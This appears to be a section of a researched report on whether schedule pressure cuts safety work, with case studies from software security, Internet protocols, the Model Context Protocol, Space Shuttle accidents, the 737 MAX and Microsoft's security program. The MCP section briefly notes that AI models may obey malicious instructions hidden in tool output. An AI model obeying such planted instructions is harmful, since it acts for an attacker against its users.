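Structural biologists are more like engineers, since they make a product and decide when it is good enough. Their race also resembles competition between technology companies, where the pressure comes from rivals rather than a deadline. But while a low-quality structure may mislead a drug designer, it will not injure anyone directly, and scientists might be more careful if it could.

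The quality of a structure is also easy for other scientists to check. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that people under pressure will cut the work that others can't measure, so quality should have suffered relatively little. It fell anyway, which gives some reason to worry about safety work that nobody outside a company can see.

However, engineers can often save time by delivering less. Drug reviewers and structural biologists couldn't do this, because a reviewer has to rule on the whole drug and a biologist has to solve the whole protein. A software team can drop a feature instead of cutting tests, as CMS did when it held back unfinished parts of HealthCare.gov in the second year. Where teams have that choice, the same pressure may do less damage to safety work than it did to drug reviews or protein structures.

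## Security flaws in first releases and later versions

If deadlines harm first versions most, the code in a first release should contain more security flaws than the code developers add later. Open-source projects are good for testing this because they record every change, which lets researchers date the code behind each flaw.

### Old and new code in OpenBSD

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) traced 140 flaws in OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. People reported the flaws between May 1998 and November 2005, while the project released 15 versions about six months apart. Of the 140 flaws, 87 (62%) were already present in version 2.3, the earliest studied. The old code contained most of the flaws because it made up most of the system. At least 61% of the code in the last version dated from version 2.3 or before.

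The table compares versions by the flaws people found within four years of each release. For versions after 2.3, it covers only new or changed code.

| Version | Lines of code (millions) | Flaws found within four years | Flaws per million lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 10.14 | 59 | 5.8 |
| 2.4 | 0.42 | 9 | 21.4 |
| 2.5 | 0.28 | 4 | 14.3 |
| 2.6 | 1.05 | 8 | 7.6 |
| 2.7 | 0.77 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 2.8 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.0 |
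| 2.9 | 2.23 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 3.0 | 0.63 | 5 | 7.9 |

Together, the seven later versions had 36 flaws in 5.78 million lines, or 6.2 per million, a slightly higher rate than version 2.3's. The researchers counted renamed files as new code, which makes versions 2.6 and 2.9 look less flawed than they were. Version 2.4 introduced encryption software, which probably attracted more people looking for flaws.

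These figures are weak evidence about first versions because OpenBSD's first release was version 2.0, not 2.3. The system began in 1996 as an offshoot of an older one, NetBSD. Before version 2.2, the developers searched the whole system for flaws and repaired many without reporting them, so the earliest code may have been much worse than the table suggests. The study also can't isolate the effect of deadlines, because every version came out on roughly the same six-month schedule.

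The old code seemed to become safer. People reported 58 flaws in it during the first half of the study and 28 during the second. Progress was slow, though, since it took at least 2.6 years to find half of the flaws. A statistical model suggested that people had found about 68% of the flaws by the end of the study, which would leave roughly 40 undiscovered.

Fewer reports could also mean that fewer people were looking, and Ozment and Schechter had no measure of that effort. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found that the number of people fixing flaws at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, changed in proportion to the number of fixes. In the earlier *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years. Ozment and Schechter had better information about when each flaw entered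 the code, but they studied a single system with unusually careful developers.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox releases. In both products, the number of flaws per line generally fell from one version to the next. The rate in newly written code rose and fell without lasting improvement, so later versions were safer mainly because developers had repaired the old code. The newest versions may look safer than they are, because half of the OpenBSD flaws lasted more than 477 days before a patch appeared, and half of the Firefox flaws lasted more than 308.

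This counts against the claim that first versions suffer most from haste. If pressure eased after the first release, later code should contain fewer flaws per line, but in these two products it did not reliably do so. However, the Firefox data begin with version 4.0, so they don't cover a first release either.

Firefox also offers some evidence about schedules. In 2011, its developers began releasing a new version every six weeks. According to Shi and colleagues, Sandy Clark and others found that this faster schedule did not necessarily lead to more flaws. But like the weekly releases of Jenkins, a six-week cycle may put little pressure on developers.

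### The quiet period after a release

A new program may have few known flaws only because nobody has studied it yet. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) examined 700 releases of 38 popular programs. Users tend to report ordinary bugs fastest just after a release, but the median release went 110 days before anyone disclosed a flaw that attackers could exploit. Clark and colleagues call this initial period the honeymoon. In 431 of the 700 releases (62%), it was longer than the wait between the first flaw and the second.

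If people found flaws at a constant rate, the first wait would be longer than the second about half the time, so 62% is only modestly higher than expected. The result also depends on whether one counts cases where developers released a new version with a flaw that was already public, which were about a fifth of the total. When Clark and colleagues included these cases, the median quiet period fell to 83 days and the first wait was typically no longer than the second.

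Clark and colleagues also found that 77% of the first flaws discovered in each release had gone unnoticed in at least one earlier version. The quiet period was relatively longer when the first flaw was in new code. They conclude that attackers need time to become familiar with a program, and that reused code gives them a head start. A completely new product might therefore have the longest quiet period, even if it is full of flaws.

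Windows XP shows how misleading counts of reported flaws can be. People reported 28 flaws in XP in its first year. Its successor, Vista, came out just over five years after XP, and in Vista's first year people reported 66 flaws in Vista and 119 in XP. Microsoft presented Vista's lower count as a success for its new security program, although XP's own first-year count had been lower still. XP is unlikely to have become four times less secure with age. By then, more people were probably looking for flaws and knew the system better.

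Suppose a first release contains 100 flaws and researchers find 2% of them in a year. A later version contains 40 flaws, and researchers find 20% of them in a year. Reports rise from two to eight a year, even though the later version has fewer than half as many flaws.

The delay also makes it harder for managers to learn from mistakes. A team that skips its security review will usually see nothing go wrong for months, and this kind of delay sustains Repenning and Sterman's capability trap.

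### Why the early Internet trusted everyone

The history of a design can sometimes explain why developers left out a safeguard, which a count of flaws cannot do. TCP and IP, the basic rules by which computers exchange data over the Internet, do not verify who sent a message. Researchers working for the US Defense Department began developing them in 1973, and people who took part have since given several reasons for the omission.

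David Clark, who had been responsible for the Internet's overall design since 1981, listed the designers' goals in order of importance in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988). The first goal was that communication should continue when parts of the network failed, because the military might need it in wartime. The network also had to support many kinds of service and work with many existing networks. Security was not among the seven goals, the last of which was keeping account of who used the network's resources. When Clark drew up goals for a future Internet around 2008, he put security first. In a commentary he added to the paper in 2013, he called it "somewhat odd" that the word "security" had not even come up.

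The designers had planned for equipment failures, but the 1988 paper does not discuss deliberate disruption of the network. The early experiments involved a few computers whose software the designers could control, so they could tolerate the risk that one would misbehave. Clark says they foresaw that misbehaving computers would become a problem in a larger network but had no idea how to approach it. More time would therefore have done little to help them.

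He has also said that the designers did think about security. SC Magazine's *Turning 30 World Wide Web SC and security grow up together* quotes him as saying that public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret, had not been invented. Encryption equipment was expensive, and everyone would have had to agree on one method because it was built into the hardware. Researchers published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976, so it was available for the later years of the design work, but it was new and slow.

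Vint Cerf, who devised TCP with Robert Kahn, has given a reason for leaving out encryption that sounds more like schedule pressure. He had been working on the project for five years and wanted to see whether it worked. Stopping to add public-key encryption "would not have aided my sense of urgency", he said in an interview quoted in the security company KnowBe4's *The internet's 'father' says it was born with two big flaws*. But he also told Business Insider that encryption might have made the network too difficult for people to adopt. KnowBe4 adds that the National Security Agency resisted encrypting TCP/IP in 1978.

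Haste may therefore have contributed, but the researchers had no launch date to meet, and any haste came from their eagerness to test an idea. All these accounts are also memories from decades later. In his 1988 paper, the source closest to the events, Clark points to other priorities and a threat that the designers did not take into account.

### Adding security to Internet routing

The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) is a better candidate for a rushed design. The Internet's tens of thousands of independently run networks use it to exchange information about which addresses each can reach. Three engineers sketched it on napkins over lunch in January 1989, and two of them produced two working versions in less than a month, according to one of the three in the foreword to *Practical BGP*. The protocol had no way to check whether the route information a network sent was true.

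A network can attract other people's traffic by announcing a false route, by mistake or on purpose. An article in ACM Queue describes an incident that sent a large share of the world's traffic through China Telecom, and others in which networks in Iceland and Belarus intercepted traffic from chosen targets.

Later versions of BGP suggest that the rush in 1989 was not the main reason for the missing checks. Engineers had more time when they revised the protocol over the next few years, but the version still in use, which dates from the mid-1990s, also accepts announcements without checking them. According to the ACM Queue article, people had known about the problem for almost two decades, and most of the proposed solutions used simple, well-understood techniques. Networks were slow to adopt them because no central authority could require it.

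In the main repair, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record naming the network that may announce it. Other networks must then check announcements against these records and reject the ones that conflict. Boston University's *Border Gateway Protocol and insecurity*, which summarizes a 2015 Washington Post article, put adoption at 5%. Sharon Goldberg, a computer scientist at the university, said even that had taken a great deal of work, and that she didn't know whether the rest would take five years or 20.

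Adoption has since sped up, but mostly for the first part. APNIC, which allocates Internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, reports the following figures for February 2026 in *Routing security in APAC* (2026).

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Routes that matched a signed record | 60.3% |
| Routes with no record | 37.7% |
| Routes that conflicted with a record | 2.0% |
| Measurement points where networks rejected conflicting routes | 26.6% |

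The first three rows cover routes for IPv4, the older and still widely used type of Internet address. If records and filtering were distributed independently of each other, a record would expose a false announcement and a network would reject it only about 16% of the time (0.603 × 0.266).

The gap between the two parts comes from who takes the risk. Publishing a record is easy and protects the publisher's own addresses, but a network that rejects conflicting routes might cut its customers off from a legitimate site because somebody else made a mistake in a record. APNIC says operators often postpone filtering for this reason, and because their older systems for setting up customers' connections make it difficult. Adding security later is therefore hard largely because it might break something that works. That risk would have been much smaller in 1989, when there were few networks to coordinate.

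Progress can be quick when operators decide to act. In Indonesia, the share of routes with valid records rose from just over 60% to 90.6% in about a year, with much of the increase between July and December 2025. But only just over 22% of measurements there showed filtering.

Even complete adoption would leave a gap, because the records verify only which network a route leads to, not the path traffic takes to get there. A newer type of record helps with this, but only about 0.5% of networks had published one, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). A more thorough method, BGPsec, must wait for the next generation of routing equipment, according to *Adoption of RPKI/ROV security protocol progressing very quickly* by SIDN, which runs the Dutch national domain. On June 29, 2026, signed records covered 67.43% of routes, the highest share yet, by another count in Ipregistry's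 *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026). Three weeks later, a paper described four classes of routing attack that nobody was checking for.

Encrypting web traffic was easier because each website could adopt it on its own, without every network cooperating. After the browser company Netscape introduced a way to do it in the mid-1990s, it still took about two decades before half of the web pages people loaded were encrypted.

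### Default passwords on connected devices

In 2016 a malicious program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of Internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers. It logged in with about 60 factory-set username and password combinations, which were often the same for every unit of a product. Mirai's operators used the devices to flood targets with traffic. In October an attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for much of a day.

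Security specialists had warned about default passwords for decades, so the manufacturers had little excuse for not knowing the risk. Giving each device its own password is also not technically difficult. A tight launch schedule might explain why a company didn't do this for its first camera, but not why it kept selling cameras with the same password for years.

Cost is a more convincing explanation. If an individual password and label add 25 cents to each device, a company that makes a million cameras saves $250,000 by leaving them out. Its customers are unlikely to notice, because a camera can take part in an attack and still work normally for its owner. Most of the loss falls on the target and the people who use its services. In the earlier example, delaying a release was worthwhile only if the company bore at least half of the loss. A camera maker with no legal liability for attacks on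 strangers bears almost none of it, so another year of development would not change its decision.

Speed and cost can also reinforce each other. According to the Lowy Institute, L0pht, a hacker group that tried to interest the US government in computer security in the 1990s, argued that technology companies gained by releasing products as fast as possible, not by making them secure. Anderson's account of software markets is similar. But a device maker with no competitors would still have little reason to spend money protecting strangers.

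It is cheap to change the password system in new products but expensive to repair devices already in people's homes. Many of the cameras could not update themselves, and some had built-in passwords that their owners had no practical way to change. Restarting a device removed Mirai from its memory, but Mirai could soon infect it again using the same password. The Chinese manufacturer Xiongmai recalled some of its cameras after the attack on Dyn.

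Britain banned universal default passwords on new consumer devices from April 2024, more than seven years after the Mirai attacks. Such bans don't protect equipment that people already own, so old cameras and routers with known passwords remain vulnerable in 2026 unless their owners have secured or replaced them. Mirai's author published its code, and other attackers have adapted it to exploit different flaws, so better passwords alone no longer protect a device.

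### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect AI systems to outside tools, such as a company's database or a calendar. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024. The first specification had no standard way to check who was connecting or what they were allowed to do. Its designers wrote that they were considering ways to add one, and that developers could use their own methods in the meantime.

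Unlike the Internet's designers, MCP's designers clearly knew about the gap and had a technique for closing it. OAuth, which lets people give one program limited access to their account on another without sharing a password, had been in wide use for more than a decade. Of these cases, MCP is therefore the best candidate for safety work that somebody postponed to release sooner, although its designers disclosed the gap.

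Another plausible reason for the delay is that the designers put local use first and left remote use until they knew how people would use it. In many early uses, the AI application and the tool ran on the same computer, and the tool had the permissions of the person who started it, so a login system would have added little. It mattered much more when the tool ran on a remote server, which the first specification also allowed. No public deadline forced the November release, and nothing in the specification shows that competition did.

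A revision in March 2025, about four months after the release, added an authorization scheme based on OAuth. Developers objected that it left each tool server too much of the work of issuing and managing permissions. In June the designers separated this work from the tool servers, so that a company could use its existing login service. They also required AI applications to specify which server a permission was for, to make it harder for a malicious server to reuse it elsewhere. Developers who had adopted the March scheme had to change their software after three months.

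That was much easier than securing Internet routes, mainly because the protocol was so young. The designers could change the specification before most of its eventual users had built anything on it. If they had waited for a perfect scheme, they would also have had less experience to base it on, and judging by the March version, they might have got it wrong. Cunningham defended this kind of early release, in which a team soon corrects the flaws in its first version. But people who connected private data to an unprotected server in the first few months were still at risk during that time.

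Publishing a scheme also doesn't make developers use it. Authorization was still optional in the November 2025 revision, a year after the first release. Even when developers use it, an AI model may follow malicious instructions hidden in the text a tool returns. A login check can confirm that a user may read an email, but not that the email is safe for the model to read. Developers can limit the damage by restricting what a model may do without a person's approval, but in 2026 they still have no reliable way to stop models from following such instructions.

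## Accident investigations that blame the schedule

The official reports on the two Space Shuttle disasters cite several documents that connect a deadline to missing safety work. The evidence of such a link is weaker for the Boeing 737 MAX, and weaker still for a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving test car.

### Challenger and the flight rate

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. A rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in a joint of one booster rocket. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch with the seals colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. On a conference call, a NASA official said he was appalled by the advice. Thiokol's managers left the call for about half an hour, overruled their engineers and recommended the launch.

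The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice against launching "in order to accommodate a major customer". Pressure from a customer is not quite the same as pressure from a schedule. The best-known evidence about schedule pressure is a remark by Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA and reportedly asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Mulloy testified that he might have said something like that, but that he was objecting to a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. Thiokol had first suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon.

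The Rogers Commission found a clearer link to the flight rate. NASA flew nine missions in 1985, scheduled 15 for 1986 and hoped to reach 24 a year by 1990. The flights came so close together that managers held Challenger's readiness review while the previous Shuttle was still in orbit. Inspectors found more O-ring damage on that Shuttle's boosters, but they finished examining them four days after the review, too late for managers to consider the damage there.

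Managers also overrode an existing safeguard. In 1985, after hot gas badly damaged an O-ring, NASA placed a launch constraint on the boosters, meaning the problem was serious enough to justify not flying. Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and the senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about it.

The commission named many other causes. Tests had exposed the faulty joint in 1977, and NASA had chosen Thiokol largely because it was cheap, according to the commission's history of the design. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center tended to keep serious problems to themselves. Money was short as well as time. Budget cuts took $83.3 million from the $285.3 million needed for spare parts and other supplies, and technicians removed 45 parts from other Shuttles to get Challenger ready. The commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed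 for the launch.

### Columbia and a date in 2004

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam fell from Columbia's fuel tank during launch and damaged its wing. The Shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) has a section on NASA's deadline of February 19, 2004, for launching Node 2, a part of the International Space Station.

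The date was realistic when managers approved it in 2001. By late summer 2002, after a series of delays, meeting it would have required ten flights in less than 16 months. NASA headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Senior managers told the board that there was no undue pressure, but employees said there was. The board judged that the evidence supported the employees.

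NASA postponed a safety investigation of the tank foam before Columbia's flight. In October 2002, a large piece of foam had come off another Shuttle's tank and struck one of its boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required engineers to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers had classified every earlier loss they knew of from that part of the tank this way, but this time they refused and asked for an analysis by December 5 instead. They later moved the due date to after Columbia's flight. The board concluded that the Node 2 schedule appeared to have influenced the decision.

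A December 2002 briefing chart lists reduced structural inspection requirements among the changes affecting the schedule margin for Node 2. The space station program was also cutting some of its testing to recover time. This is good evidence that the deadline reduced safety work, but these cuts did not cause the loss of Columbia, which resulted from a foam strike.

The deadline also can't explain why NASA began tolerating falling foam. The original design rules prohibited it, yet debris damaged the Shuttle on every flight. In 1992, nine years before managers chose the Node 2 date, one NASA office called the damage an "accepted flight risk". NASA's safety office later estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same area again, but the board found that it had come off there on about one flight in ten. The board also blamed years of budget cuts, reliance on past success and barriers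 that kept engineers' concerns from reaching managers.

### Did NASA knowingly trade safety for time?

When the sociologist Diane Vaughan first read about Challenger, she thought it looked like a typical case of misconduct, she told Columbia Magazine (*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*). She changed her mind after studying the records. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that the accident resulted from a mistake and that nobody had knowingly broken the rules to launch on time.

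Vaughan argues that engineers and managers gradually came to accept damage they had once considered abnormal. When the O-rings first came back burned, engineers studied them and decided the joint could tolerate the damage. The next safe flight seemed to confirm their judgment, which made it easier to accept slightly worse damage later. She calls this the normalization of deviance. If she is right, the managers believed the joint was safe enough and did not think they were giving up safety to save time.

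The commission's own history supports much of this account. Engineers found the first O-ring damage after the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, well before the flight rate strained the program. As more damage appeared, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount they considered acceptable.

Vaughan's account is harder to reconcile with the night before the launch, when engineers said that flying was unsafe but could not prove it. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, presented their advice and later joined the managers who reversed it. He testified that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that the boosters were ready, but that evening it was trying to prove they would fail. Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers who objected most strongly, thought managers were under great pressure to launch.

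Whether a later deadline could have helped depends on which side of this disagreement is right. If managers knew the joint was dangerous but lacked the time to fix it, a few more months might have saved the crew. If they thought the joint was acceptable, they would probably have used those months for something else.

Vaughan did, however, consider production pressure part of the culture that made people accept the damage, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* explains. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, wrote that when engineers could not finish their work in time to keep up the launch schedule, people altered the safety criteria, "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments", so that the Shuttle could still fly. Once everyone is used to the new criteria, nobody has to choose between safety and the schedule, because the flight appears to meet the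 standard. Relaxing the schedule at that point would not restore the old criteria.

### Safety work before and after the first flight

Challenger was lost on the Shuttle program's 25th mission and Columbia on its 113th, which counts against the claim that deadlines mainly harm first versions. According to the Rogers Commission, the program concentrated for a long time on the first mission, and its staff developed a process that "checked and rechecked everything". That process took too much time and labor for the flight rate NASA wanted.

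Safety work then declined as the Shuttle aged. NASA declared it operational in 1982, after four test flights. The commission found that Marshall's safety staff shrank even as flights became more frequent, apparently because managers thought routine flights needed less checking. In 1983 NASA relaxed its rules on reporting problems to senior managers. Nobody thought to invite a safety engineer to the conference call before the Challenger launch.

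The commission objected that the Shuttle was still in research and development, so Challenger might count as an early version in engineering terms. Columbia is harder to describe that way, since the Shuttle had been flying for more than 20 years by then.

However, the commission also described a hurried first version. NASA planned to launch two spacecraft towards Jupiter from the Shuttle in May 1986, using a new version of a rocket stage called Centaur. If it missed the launch period, it would have to wait a year for the planets to line up again. NASA planned safety improvements for a later military version of the Centaur but, because of the rush, did not approve them for the two Jupiter launches. After the Challenger accident, it set aside more than $75 million to add them.

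This is the best evidence in these reports that a deadline can strip safety work from a first version. NASA knew about the improvements and intended to make them on the later model, so ignorance is not a good explanation. The commission also explicitly blamed the rush. But NASA canceled the Centaur missions, so we can't know whether the final safety review would have stopped the missions from flying without the improvements.

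In a more recent case, Boeing's Starliner carried astronauts for the first time in June 2024, and several thrusters failed as it approached the space station. NASA brought it back empty, and its two astronauts returned on another spacecraft after more than nine months in orbit. Investigators completed a 312-page report in November 2025, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Boeing Starliner*, and NASA released it in February 2026.

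According to SpaceQ, the investigators wrote that being close to launch for several years had "dictated a restrictive risk reduction initiative" and exhausted the staff. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that more than 30 launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", according to Michigan Public (2026). Starliner was years late by then, so its engineers had been given far more time than originally planned. But a project that always seems close to launch may never have a chance to start safety work that takes months. Three years of short postponements may therefore be less useful than a single three-year delay.

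The investigators blamed schedule pressure, but not as the main cause. They also blamed Boeing's poor systems engineering and weak supervision of subcontractors, and a NASA contract that limited what the agency knew about how Boeing was developing the spacecraft. Isaacman considered decision-making and leadership the most troubling failures.

### The 737 MAX and Uber's test car

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) presents the conclusions of an 18-month investigation by Democratic majority staff. It lists five main factors, starting with production pressures, according to JURIST's *House committee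 finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

Boeing was trying to catch up with a competing Airbus model, and its managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. The dispute most clearly linked to the schedule was over the cable that controls the rudder. Specialists at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted better protection for the cable in case an engine broke apart. Boeing objected, partly because a redesign would affect its schedule. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports that investigators found FAA managers had overruled their own experts "at the behest of Boeing". The rudder cable played no part in either 737 MAX crash.

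Lack of time is a less convincing explanation for the faults in MCAS. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had more than four years to act on this before the FAA certified the plane in March 2017. It also had a financial reason to make the software seem unimportant, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. A later deadline would not have removed that incentive. The committee also cited faulty technical assumptions, a culture of concealment, and conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who did safety work on the FAA's behalf.

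In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Of the four fatal cases, this is the clearest example of an early version, because the technology was still under development. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also cut the test operators in each car from two to one, and police found that the operator was watching a television show.

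*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) report on a crash in which an Uber test vehicle hit a pedestrian, Herzberg. In a letter to the federal road safety agency, the NTSB identified two safety issues: Uber's inadequate safety culture and the lack of requirements for managing risk in tests of automated driving systems. It did not list schedule pressure. According to Automotive Fleet's *'Inadequate Safety Culture' to Blame for Uber's Automated Vehicle Crash* (2019), the NTSB also named Herzberg's impairment and weak state oversight as contributing causes.

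Uber had earlier warnings. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes 37 other crashes and incidents, most of them minor, that Uber's test cars had been in while driving themselves. Uber may have been in a hurry because it was competing with other developers, but the NTSB's findings are not evidence that a deadline led it to neglect safety.

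### Why most accidents follow late projects

Even if every accident investigation found that the project was late, that would not show that lateness causes accidents. Suppose nine in ten projects run late and every project, late or not, has a 1% chance of an accident. Among 10,000 projects, we would expect 90 accidents on the 9,000 late ones and ten on the 1,000 on-time ones. Nine in ten accidents would follow a late project even though lateness has no effect on the risk.

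This share changes little when lateness does have an effect, as the table shows. The last column gives the chance that four accidents picked at random would all follow late projects.

| Effect of lateness on risk | Accidents on 9,000 late projects | Accidents on 1,000 punctual projects | Share that follow late projects | Chance that all four do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves it | 45 | 10 | 82% | 45% |
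| None | 90 | 10 | 90% | 66% |
| Doubles it | 180 | 10 | 95% | 81% |

Even if all four projects were late, that would therefore be only weak evidence that lateness is dangerous. To measure the effect, we would also need to know how many safe projects were late. If 2% of late projects had accidents and 1% of punctual ones did, for example, lateness would double the risk.

Accident investigators rarely study cases like the Shuttle flight of November 2002, which NASA launched with the same Node 2 deadline and the same unfinished foam analysis as Columbia's last flight. That Shuttle returned safely. If Columbia had too, investigators might never have examined the screen saver or the postponed analysis.

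The Columbia board found a similar problem in its own data. Five of the seven known losses of foam from one part of the tank had occurred on Columbia's flights, which seemed too many to be a coincidence. Columbia probably stood out because NASA had looked at its tanks more often. The board realized that NASA had usable pictures of that area from 26 of Columbia's 28 missions, but only 14 of Discovery's 30.

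Despite this problem, the briefing chart and the decision on the Centaur improvements are evidence that schedules reduced safety work in those projects.

### How Apollo met its deadline

In 1961, President Kennedy set NASA the goal of landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, five months before the deadline. The Rogers Commission suggested that NASA might have coped with the schedule pressure on the Shuttle if it had insisted on the "exactingly thorough procedures" of the Apollo program. Apollo had separate but overlapping safety, reliability and quality staff, so one group could catch a problem that another had missed.

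Apollo's safety work was sometimes inadequate. In January 1967, a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts. NASA then waited more than 20 months before flying another crew, while engineers redesigned the spacecraft and removed flammable materials. It could wait that long because almost three years remained before the deadline. It also had far more money for Apollo than it would later have for the Shuttle.

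NASA could also change the order of its missions. When the lunar lander fell behind schedule in 1968, the agency sent Apollo 8 around the Moon without it, which gave engineers more time to finish the lander. A software team does something similar when it holds back an unfinished feature instead of cutting its tests.

But Apollo 8 was also a gamble. It was the first crewed flight of the Saturn V, engines had failed on the rocket's previous flight, and engineers had tested their repairs only on the ground. Apollo shows that a large project can meet a fixed date while keeping strong safety checks, but it is famous because it succeeded, so we can't use it to estimate how often the same protections would work.

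## Changes companies made to their own development

In December 2001, two months after releasing Windows XP, Microsoft announced that a flaw in it could let an attacker take control of a computer over the Internet. Thurrott's *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* (2002) traces the company's security program to one executive's reaction to this embarrassment. On January 15, 2002, Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, sent every employee a memo on "Trustworthy computing", which The Register reprinted. He wrote that "we need to choose security" when faced with a choice between adding features and fixing security problems.

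A memo alone does not change engineers' deadlines. Bill Gates's memo on trustworthy computing began Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, as Cherry noted in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (2002). Cherry thought this initiative was more likely to succeed than the earlier two, partly because it came from the company's top executive.

### Two months without new features

Microsoft then halted development of Windows while engineers searched millions of lines of existing code for flaws and took training in writing secure software. Microsoft says more than 11,000 engineers stopped their normal work for ten weeks. InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* gives a figure of more than 8,500 engineers for two months, at a cost of over $100 million.

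During the halt, engineers could check old code without falling behind on features, because nobody was supposed to be writing any. Michael Howard, a security manager at Microsoft, told Network World that the company had also delayed products such as Windows Server 2003 by nine months because of security issues.

The halt was expensive even for Microsoft. CERIAS's *What security push?*, a blog post from a security research center at Purdue University, relays a Microsoft employee's claim that responding to a major flaw often cost the company close to $1 million, but could not confirm the figure. If it is right, the halt had to prevent about 100 major flaws for Microsoft to recover its cost, or fewer if customers' avoided losses are also counted.

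Microsoft could not stop work for ten weeks before every release, so it built security into its normal process. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the steps. Developers list likely attacks while designing the product, scan the code with automated tools while writing it, and then review and test it for security. Before release, a central security team reviews the product a final time and decides whether it is ready for customers.

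This last step is a release gate, a type of control that some AI companies have since adopted. It prevents a product manager who is running late from simply canceling the security work, and it gives the team a reason to do the early steps on time, since a failed review just before launch would cause a longer delay. But a gate works only if executives support the reviewers when they say no. Howard said the process was "absolutely mandatory" by order of Gates and Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*.

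### Did Windows become safer?

Microsoft reported issuing nine security bulletins rated critical or important for Windows Server 2003 in the product's first 320 days on sale, down from 40 in the first 320 days of Windows 2000 Server.

Critics objected that the older bulletins used a different rating scale, with no "important" level. Microsoft replied in *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) that it had re-rated the old bulletins under the new rules. That made the comparison fairer, although Microsoft still assigned the ratings itself.

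A bulletin can also cover more than one flaw. In April 2004, the month after the 320-day period for Windows Server 2003 ended, Microsoft announced 14 flaws in a single bulletin. They affected several versions of Windows, including Windows Server 2003.

Between the two products, Microsoft also turned off more services by default, so a flaw in one of those services threatened fewer customers and might get a lower rating. That made customers safer but does not show that the code was better. In late 2003 the company began publishing most patches once a month, which made it easier to cover several flaws in one bulletin.

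Security bulletin counts can also rise because a company is looking harder for flaws. Thurrott reported that by mid-September 2002 Microsoft had issued 48 bulletins that year and was on course to pass the previous year's record of 60. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) had warned within days of the memo that such progress would be hard to measure.

The fall from 40 bulletins to nine is large enough that the program probably caused some of it, but nobody can say how much. The nine-month delay is better evidence about deadlines, because it shows that executives can put security ahead of a launch date if they want to.

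### The stolen key

In May and June 2023, Chinese hackers broke into the Microsoft email accounts of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had stolen a signing key, a secret code that let them forge proof of identity. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to study major cyberattacks, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the break-in "should never have occurred".

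Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. Its staff had been replacing such keys by hand but stopped after a large outage in 2021, and the company did not prioritize automating the work. Other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the lapse. The board found that Microsoft's culture gave security too little weight and that the company had drifted from the principles of the Gates memo. It advised Microsoft's leaders to consider putting new features second until security improved substantially.

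The key was seven years old and no launch date prevented Microsoft from replacing it, so this was not a case of haste before a first release. It looks more like the neglect of maintenance in Repenning and Sterman's capability trap. It also shows a limit of the development process, because a gate can stop a team from releasing unsafe software but does not make anyone replace an old key in a service that is already running.

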